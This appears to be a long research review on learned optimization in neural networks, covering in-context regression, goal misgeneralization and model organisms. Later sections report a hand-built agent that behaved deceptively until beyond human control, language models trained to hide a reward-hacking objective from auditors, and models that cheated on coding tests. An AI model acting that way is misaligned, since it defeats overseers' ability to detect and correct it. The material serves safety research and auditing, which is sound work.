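A network can also run a process that optimizes something other than routes or moves. Given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, a language model will usually supply the French one. It has learned the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One explanation is that training has produced an optimizer that fits a small model to the examples within the network's activations, much as gradient descent fits a network to its training data.

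### A task with a known best answer

Researchers mostly test this idea on linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the natural statistical solutions are already known, so researchers can check which one a trained network resembles.

In the main experiments of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), each problem consisted of ten example input-output pairs and a new input, the query. Every input was a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers computed the outputs from ten hidden weights, which they drew anew for each problem. They trained the network to predict the query's output with as little squared error as possible. The network never saw the same problem twice, so memorizing old ones would not help.

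### One gradient step in one layer

Suppose that the rule is y = wx, with one unknown number w. The usual loss on N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and a step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the bracket is just −yᵢ, so w becomes (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ after one step. The prediction for a query x_q is then

(η/N) Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_q)

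An attention head computes something very similar. Each earlier position provides a key k and a value v, and the position that makes the prediction provides a query q. The head multiplies q by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Linear attention leaves this out, so its output is

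Σ vᵢ·(kᵢ·q)

If the key is xᵢ, the query is x_q and the value is yᵢ multiplied by η/N, the two formulas are identical.

Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x, with a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2. One gradient step gives w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, which predicts 3. The attention head multiplies the query by the two keys to get 3 and 6, and its output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

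A second step moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A third step moves the prediction to 5.25, and each further step halves the remaining distance to the right answer, 6. A second attention layer can make the second step because the first layer also updates the examples. It subtracts from each output the value predicted by the w from the first step, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The same sum over these remainders is 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, and adding it to the first prediction, 3, gives 4.5.

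### Does training find this solution?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with one step of gradient descent with the best step size. The two had the same loss and made almost identical predictions, even when the researchers changed the scale of the inputs after training. A layer with weights halfway between the trained ones and ones set by hand to perform the gradient step did equally well, so the match extends to the weights.

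This is strong evidence about what the layer computes, but weaker evidence that training favours optimizers. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for such data, a single layer of linear attention has the lowest possible loss when it implements one gradient step. Such a layer can do little more than add up products of its inputs. Deeper networks can compute a wider range of functions, and the ones von Oswald and colleagues trained improved on plain gradient descent by also rescaling the inputs.

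### From regression to predicting sequences

These networks had received ready-made pairs and had trained specifically to learn from examples. In a further study, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each item was a list of numbers s that described the state of a system. To get the next state, the researchers multiplied the current one by a matrix and added noise. Each sequence had its own random matrix, so the network had to infer the matrix from the sequence itself. They proposed that the network keeps an estimate Φ of the matrix in its activations and improves it by reducing

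L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ·s_{t′}‖²

where the sum runs over the steps seen so far. This would be the mesa-objective.

The network first has to assemble pairs of neighbouring states. A linear probe could read the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but earlier states much less well. When the researchers supplied the pairs directly, a single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer version, they replaced each head's 3,200 weights with a formula containing only 16 adjustable numbers, and performance barely dropped.

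That formula was difficult to interpret, so the researchers used probes to study deeper networks. With each layer, it became easier to read out both the next state and a rescaled version of the current state, in which directions that vary little in the data count for more. This rescaling, called preconditioning, lets gradient descent make progress in all directions at a similar rate. The researchers concluded that the network improves its estimate and the preconditioning together.

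Standard transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same error as three and seven steps of this proposed algorithm, at every sequence length. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to resemble the networks. Still, matching errors and successful probes are weaker evidence than the matching weights of the single layer.

The network might instead find the most similar earlier state and copy what came after it, which would require sharply nonlinear attention. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. With high-dimensional states, this made little difference except in the first layer, which has to copy. The later layers therefore don't seem to look up the nearest match.

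The results also extended beyond fully observed linear systems. When the network received only part of each state, it combined several past observations at each position, as the theory predicts. When the system was nonlinear, early layers learned features that resembled the nonlinear part of the true rule, which reduced the rest of the task to linear regression.

### An optimizer built in by design

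If transformers need many layers to approximate a least-squares fit, a layer that computes the fit directly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one in 2023 and called it the mesa-layer. For each position, it finds the Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φ·kᵢ‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

where the second term discourages extreme estimates. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer transformers on the synthetic tasks. This fits the theory, though a good solver for a regression problem would help whether or not ordinary transformers use a similar method.

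The original layer could process only one position at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced its method with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative way to solve linear equations, which can run at many positions in parallel. The researchers trained language models with up to a billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text, keeping the rest of the design the same for every type of model.

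MesaNet, which solves the inner problem fully, averaged a perplexity of 13.79 over six text collections, about the same as a transformer (lower perplexity means better prediction). Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that takes one gradient step per token, averaged 13.87, so solving the inner problem fully lowered perplexity by less than 1%. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. It scored 10.1% on unscrambling words from 100 examples, compared with the transformer's 7.0%, but only 41.8% on recalling information from the prompt, compared with the transformer's 52.3%.

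The solver normally ran for 30 steps. When allowed to stop once its answer was accurate enough, it averaged about nine steps with no loss of performance. The researchers still regard the extra computation as the model's main drawback.

MesaNet is not evidence that training produces optimizers, because programmers wrote its solver. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, training discovers only the objectives here. It determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression problem each layer solves.

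### Gradient descent or something faster?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers improve too quickly for gradient descent. They compared networks with Newton's method, which solves the regression by estimating an inverse. With one unknown, the exact answer is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which for the two example points is 10/5. The method starts with a rough guess m for 1/5 and repeatedly replaces it with

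m_new = 2m − 5m²

then predicts with w = 10m. If m starts at 0.1, its first prediction is the same as that of gradient descent, but it soon moves ahead:

| Prediction for x = 3 | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| Fourth | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the relative error. Fu and colleagues trained a separate output stage for every layer to see what each would predict. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. The networks also worked on data that vary much more in some directions than in others, a property that greatly slows gradient descent.

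This rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but not the 2023 account, whose preconditioning also approximates an inverse. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent matched the speed of Newton's method in this way. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the procedure.

Other results show what transformers could compute rather than what they learn. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers can also approximate such methods for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes an earlier construction that approximates the exact solution directly, using layer normalization, a standard transformer component, for the division.

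### How many tasks does it take?

Another account describes the network's answers rather than the steps it takes to reach them. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and updates those probabilities with each example. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two such learners with transformers trained on mixtures of a fixed number of tasks. The memorizing learner's prior covers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalizing learner's prior covers every task that the same source could have produced.

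Suppose training contained only lines with slopes of 1 and 2.5, with little noise. Given the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the memorizing learner would choose the slope 2.5 and predict 7.5 for a query of 3. The generalizing learner would predict about 6.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing learner, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalized at first and switched to memorizing after longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but memorizing many tasks requires a more complex solution, and training favours simple solutions until the network has seen enough data to justify a complex one. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted numbers, predicted the networks' outputs throughout training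 almost perfectly, without using their weights.

This supports the 2019 prediction that variety favours a general procedure over stored answers, at least for regression. But a general procedure that appears early in training may not last.

The Bayesian account doesn't compete directly with gradient descent or Newton's method. If the hidden weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, the best Bayesian prediction is a form of least squares, which both methods can approach. The account also correctly predicts that a learned procedure will suit its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that preconditioning learned on one kind of data may be less than ideal, or even harmful, on another.

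### Do language models learn this way?

Hardly any of this evidence shows what happens in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that most of it supports only the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent, not that pretraining produces such weights, because the experiments trained and tested networks on the same kind of regression problem.

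They also compared the hand-built solution with LLaMA-7B, a small open language model. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the solution's weight matrices would be zero, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse. This argument isn't decisive, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that only certain products of the matrices matter, so many other sets of weights would compute the same thing.

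The order of examples provides a better test. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models' answers often change with the order. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B (trained its weights further) on the examples, and found that this changed its outputs differently from putting the examples in the prompt. The order test rules out the simplest form of gradient descent but not every form. In most language models, each position receives information only from earlier ones, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that the attention construction then amounts to gradient descent on one example after another. With a step size that never shrinks, this process need not reach the best answer.

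Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that examples in a prompt affect a language model's activations much as fine-tuning does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn in context. On one measure, where 1 means that the examples and fine-tuning change the activations in exactly the same direction, trained models scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five tasks, and untrained ones between 0.04 and 0.18. The similarity therefore isn't evidence of anything the models learned in training.

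Deutch and colleagues also had a structural reason for doubt, which is that fine-tuning changes each layer using information from later layers, and that information isn't available to the layer during a forward pass. A version of gradient descent without this information resembled in-context learning more closely, but the scores remained low. These results are evidence against gradient descent on the whole language model, but they don't rule out gradient descent on a much smaller model held in the activations, which is what the regression experiments found.

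Tests that compare only behaviour have not settled the matter. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. The evidence on Bayesian learning is also mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed language models sequences of biased coin flips. The models began with skewed expectations but updated them roughly as a Bayesian would. However, a Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't drift on average as it generates more data from them, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models broke this rule. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) still described the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent as debated.

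### Agents that learn how to learn from reward

Regression involves no actions, but researchers had already trained agents to learn within their activations. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained a small recurrent network on bandit problems in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The player has to balance trying both machines against using the one that looks better. Each episode had new machines and lasted 100 turns, and before each turn the network received its last action and the resulting reward.

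After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on new machines. It still learned which machine was better, and lost less reward than two well-known hand-written methods, UCB and Thompson sampling. Only the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem, did better. The results are averages of the best five of 100 training settings. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance, so it was learning from reward through its activations.

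In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently obtained similar results and also trained an agent to navigate visual environments. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such agents learn to explore because they are trained to maximize total reward over several episodes in the same environment, and information gained early helps them get more reward later.

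Four years later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined networks of this kind on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. For the simplest bandits, an optimal player only has to remember how often each machine has paid out and how often it hasn't. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the agent's internal state into the optimal player's, and another to do the reverse. The translated states produced nearly the right outputs, so the agent seems to track equivalent information. These outputs are better evidence than the match between the states themselves, which was often no closer than in an untrained network, possibly because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its past inputs.

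None of this requires search. A good player must base its choices on past rewards, but it can do so by updating a few counts and applying a heuristic to them. This is a learned learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that the agent compares plans or represents an objective.

More recent work studies language models. Gwern Branwen's *'meta-learning' directory* lists a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues on using this kind of training to make language-model agents explore. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied models that receive earlier answers together with their scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. In real models, they found that outputs shifted towards high-scoring answers, which also received more attention. But the equivalence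 is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a model that had only learned to imitate good examples would behave in much the same way.

### Does fitting a line count as mesa-optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues described their 2023 networks as a concrete toy model of the learned internal optimization that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. The networks search over possible values of Φ to reduce squared error, and they learned this procedure in training without anyone specifying it. If gradient descent on weights is optimization, it is hard to see why the same procedure on activations would not be.

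This argument is stronger for deep networks than for a single layer. One step from zero computes a weighted sum without checking how good any candidate is. With several steps, each one after the first uses the errors left by the previous estimate, although the network doesn't need to calculate the loss itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues object that such a network isn't an agent. Its objective measures how well a rule fits the numbers in its input, not what happens in the world. Optimizing harder would improve its predictions but give it no more reason to choose one outcome over another. On this view, the Sokoban network is the more relevant example, even though its objective is less explicit, because its plans control its actions.

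Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. In-context regression is good evidence that ordinary training can produce an optimization process, and researchers can write down its inner objective more precisely than in any other case. But it provides almost no evidence about whether training produces systems that pursue goals.

This research includes a harmless example of an inner objective that doesn't suit a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence predictors a regression problem written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had learned to predict every item from the one before it, and they applied the same procedure here, so they also predicted x₂ from y₁, although the two are unrelated. Their errors rose briefly before falling, and stayed higher than necessary until the researchers trained a separator symbol to place between the pairs.

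Agents that learn from reward are more relevant to the question of goals, because their inner learning determines what they do. Their aims still depend on how they were trained. The usual training procedure leaves them indifferent to risk and to situations in which they lack knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) showed that modified procedures can make them sensitive to one or the other, and in its experiments the agents' preferences changed as the researchers intended.

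## Has anyone produced a learned planner with a goal other than the one it was trained on?

Nobody appears to have published a clear example of a network that learned to plan and then competently pursued a goal that conflicted with its training. Some agents have learned a wrong goal, but they may not use search to pursue it. The Sokoban network does search, though its goal isn't seriously wrong. In other systems, researchers wrote the search themselves or deliberately trained the system to pursue the wrong goal.

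### Three requirements

In a complete example of what worried Hubinger and colleagues in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, training would have to produce both the search and the goal. The goal would also have to depart from the base objective in new situations while the system stayed competent.

Suppose the delivery planner was trained only with customers at the place farthest from the depot. The criteria "reach the customer" and "reach the farthest place" would then earn the same reward, and training could produce either. When a new customer moves in at junction B, a planner that learned the second criterion still drives to the farthest place, and it finds another route there if a street on the way closes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a more accurate model of the world usually helps an agent in unfamiliar situations, but can make it better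 at reaching the wrong goal if its learned idea of reward is wrong.

### The moved coin

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to demonstrate it. The paper's best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

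When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out if it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the network's own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to that estimate. The network had therefore learned two different wrong goals, one in its actions and one in its reward estimate.

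Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward there, and came to pursue the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found wrong goals in other games too. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 cases. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

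### Wrong goals in other systems

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added examples from a wider range of systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training a companion bot always showed it the right order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe each penalty. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because the agent still navigated well in that case.

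Another of their examples involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question.

Recent work suggests that wrong goals follow patterns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, including shapes and colours absent from training. To test whether the choices were coherent, they gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

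1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the choice between the red line and the yellow gem, so the preference depends on the particular objects and training.

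### Why these experiments don't show search

The coin agent could behave as it does by following a rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way", without comparing any plans. The agent in the sphere game needs only to follow its companion. Mazes are harder, but a network could learn rules of thumb for moving towards a corner or a colour. None of these experiments tested for competing plans inside the network.

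The definitions don't require search either. Shah and colleagues call a goal any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving, and say the system need not represent the goal internally. Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by seeking some goal or by following a fixed rule that maps what lies directly ahead to a move. On artificial paths in a small grid, they estimated the probability of goal-seeking at above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and 7% for paths that wandered randomly. Like MEG, the measure depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish a planner from an agent with good heuristics.

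Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. One co-author later commented online that this is partly a matter of definition, and that an agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably be called an optimizer. Under the strict definition, the coin agent meets the requirements for a learned goal and a competent departure from the base objective, but it has not been shown to search.

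### A goal that researchers could partly move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of a goal represented inside one of these agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights from Langosco and colleagues. The network had learned to find cheese that was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

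The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the agent's choice 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances predicted it 82.4% of the time, so the choice was not random. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. A planner that compared walking distances should not be affected by straight-line distance, so this looks more like a heuristic.

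About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, and the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

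Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, to a high value. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the agent gave to each move on the direct path to the new target, and calculated

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a typical probability per move. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.695 per move, the agent would complete a ten-move path without a single deviation only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive by a less direct way. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

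The maze network thus has a learned goal that researchers can partly locate and change. The experiments don't show how it turns the cheese's position into a route, so they leave open whether it searches.

### Redirecting a learned search

If a network contained a general search process with a separate goal, researchers might be able to replace the goal. The post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the search process and the network's internal concept for something they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and connect the two. This would remove the problem of a learned goal that differs from the intended one. But they would still have to choose the right target, and the post warns that a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

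The proposal assumes that the network has concepts that people can recognize and a search that works for many goals. In the discussion below the post, one critic argued that efficient networks will consider few plans, so they will depend mostly on generating good candidates. Changing the goal would then achieve little if the network still generated candidates suited to the old one. Another critic gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules for judging who is winning and tables of solved endgames would no longer help if its goal became to have as many pawns as possible.

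The post's author replied that a search can generate heuristics for new goals by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. The same method would give the delivery planner a rough estimate for any address, whereas a learned habit of turning towards A helps with only some addresses.

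Findings on small networks partly support the critics. The network that fills dead ends can only connect points in a maze, and the Sokoban network has no separate goal to replace. Mini and colleagues could partly redirect their maze network, but nobody has shown that it searches. The proposal is therefore still untested on a network that is known to search and has a goal researchers can change independently of the search.

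### A hand-built planner

Because training a planner is difficult, one hobbyist wrote one instead. The agent started at (0, 0) on a grid and was rewarded in training for climbing while staying close to the diagonal y = x. Training covered only heights up to 5, and from height 6 on, the agent was treated as beyond human control.

The hobbyist programmed a tree search that looked up to 12 steps ahead. The hobbyist also built in a perfect model of the grid, information about when people could control the agent, and the way training would change its weights. Only the estimate of the loss came from training. In the first version, the agent behaved deceptively, following the diagonal until people could no longer control it and then leaving the diagonal. But the code had a bug that let the agent reduce its predicted loss by changing the estimate. After the hobbyist fixed this, 11 of 20 runs produced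 agents that mostly or fully kept to the diagonal. Two showed the deceptive pattern more weakly than before, and the other seven either strayed openly or failed to climb far.

The experiment shows that a learned estimate of the loss can be wrong outside the training area and that a planner may then act on the error. It is no evidence that training would produce such a planner. The hobbyist also supplied the planner's knowledge of its own training, which is what matters most for deceptive behaviour.

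### A language model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 and trained a goal into a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the experiment. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Reward models have biases that give some answers higher scores than they deserve. One team trained a language model to exploit such biases and not to reveal that it did so. Other teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was.

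The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several identified the hidden objective and the specific biases, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get a model to reveal information by asking it to write the user's next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

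Anthropic also built a similar organism from the open language model Llama. Simple methods based only on prompts failed to reveal its objective. But one internal feature of the original Llama, related to reinforcement learning, was active when the new model exploited the biases. Anthropic did not run an auditing game with this model, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped auditors.

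In a larger collection of models, the chance of finding a hidden behaviour depended heavily on how researchers had trained it in. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess and had an AI investigator question them. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, which generated many text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% overall and to more than 80% for models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations, and the same was broadly true of tools that read the models' activations.

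### What construction leaves out

If researchers choose a goal and train a model for it directly, the model hasn't departed from the base objective of that training. Marks and colleagues' model pursues something its users wouldn't want, but the training team intended it to. The model is useful for testing auditors, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces a hidden goal. The published tests also don't show that the model searches internally for ways to achieve its goal.

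An implanted goal may also leave different traces inside the network than one that emerged naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites Szablewski and colleagues (2026), who found that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the organism. An auditing tool that finds an implanted goal might therefore be detecting traces of how it was implanted.

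A hand-written planner has a separate goal because programmers wrote it that way. The Sokoban network shows that a learned search need not have a separate goal, so methods for finding or replacing a goal may work on a hand-written planner but fail on a learned one.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a partly constructed example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers questions marked A and refuses otherwise identical questions marked B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions marked A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always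 answered as Alice.

In their simplified mathematical model, each character i has a preference value that determines its probability wᵢ. Training changes this value at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the character's average reward and R is the average for the whole mixture. With equal probabilities and rewards of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, Alice's value rises at a rate of 0.25 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Their behaviour on questions outside the training set doesn't enter the formula, so training can select a character that fails there. But the researchers wrote both characters in advance, they call the construction artificial, and choosing between two characters isn't planning.

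*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an attempt that did not implant a goal. The researchers trained two large open language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks they could pass by cheating, to see whether they would also learn worse behaviour. The models learned to cheat but did not become egregiously misaligned. Cheating went against the developers' intentions but earned the reward, so it did not depart from the base objective.

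The closest case is still the Sokoban network, but Taufeeque and colleagues report only one departure from its reward, the missing step penalty. *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, the post that announced the network's release, says it is unclear whether the network will behave as if it were maximizing a utility. Tests on unfamiliar levels have not revealed a different goal either. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent still planned routes from boxes to targets when a level had more of both than any in training, so both its planning and its intended goal generalized to those levels.

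Variety in training may be one reason nobody has produced a planner with a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied environments to favour search, but varying the coin's position, even in a few levels, taught the agent the right goal. To get a planner with a wrong goal, researchers would probably have to vary everything that makes planning useful while keeping one misleading feature constant. Langosco and colleagues did something similar, but nobody has shown that their agents plan. The Sokoban researchers trained agents that do plan, but their training didn't include a misleading feature of this kind.

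### Is it safe to build one?

Some critics compare deliberately creating misaligned systems to gain-of-function research in biology, which alters organisms in ways that may enhance their abilities, for example by making a virus more dangerous. The hobbyist's experiment prompted one such discussion, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* Critics worry that a malicious person could reuse a published method, or that researchers eager for results would take risks with more capable systems. The hobbyist thought the toy agent was very unlikely to advance AI capabilities, but acknowledged that AI coding assistants could put pieces of the published code into other programs.

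Supporters reply that many such experiments carry no risk of escape and can reveal problems before they appear in systems that matter. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued in 2023 that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that trick their own training process. Some also reject the comparison with biology, arguing that a new laboratory virus would probably never have arisen naturally, whereas misaligned AI may well arise without anyone trying to make it.

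For small organisms, the reply is convincing. A Sokoban network can only choose moves in a puzzle, and a wrong goal would not give it any other abilities. The argument is weaker for capable language models, especially if they can use tools or if anyone can download them, because the organism could then do harm itself. A small learned planner with a wrong goal would therefore be a relatively safe way to study the combination that is still missing:

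| Organism | Search came from training? | Goal came from training? | Competent departure from the base objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | not shown | yes, judging by behaviour | yes |
| Agent that follows a companion | not shown | yes, judging by behaviour | yes |
| Maze network with cheese | not shown | yes, and partly located in its activations | yes, in some mazes |
| Sokoban network | yes | partly, with no separate stored goal | only slightly, and harmlessly |
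| Hobbyist's grid agent | no, written by hand | yes, as an estimate of the loss | in a few runs |
| Language model with a hidden objective | not shown | yes, but deliberately trained in | no, since its trainers chose the objective |
| Alice and Bob model | not shown | partly, since training selected a pre-written character | yes, on questions left out of reinforcement learning |
| Language models that cheat on coding tasks | not shown | unclear | no, since cheating earned reward |

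## Do large language models plan ahead without writing the plan down?

A language model that plans how to achieve a hidden objective may write the plan in its chain of thought, where people can read it, but the plan could also exist only in its activations. Most research on unwritten plans concerns rhyming couplets. Because of the rhyme, researchers know in advance which later word matters and roughly where it will appear.

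### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, writes a rhyming line, it often represents possible last words before it starts the line. Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that the model mostly improvised until the last word and only then looked for a rhyme, which is possible because a language model produces one token at a time.

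The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates part of a model using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable word or idea. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

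When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also promoted the comparison that begins with "like". Steering at other positions had no effect. The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a line about the silver moon, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the features seem to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

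This is good evidence that a plan for the last word can shape a whole line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

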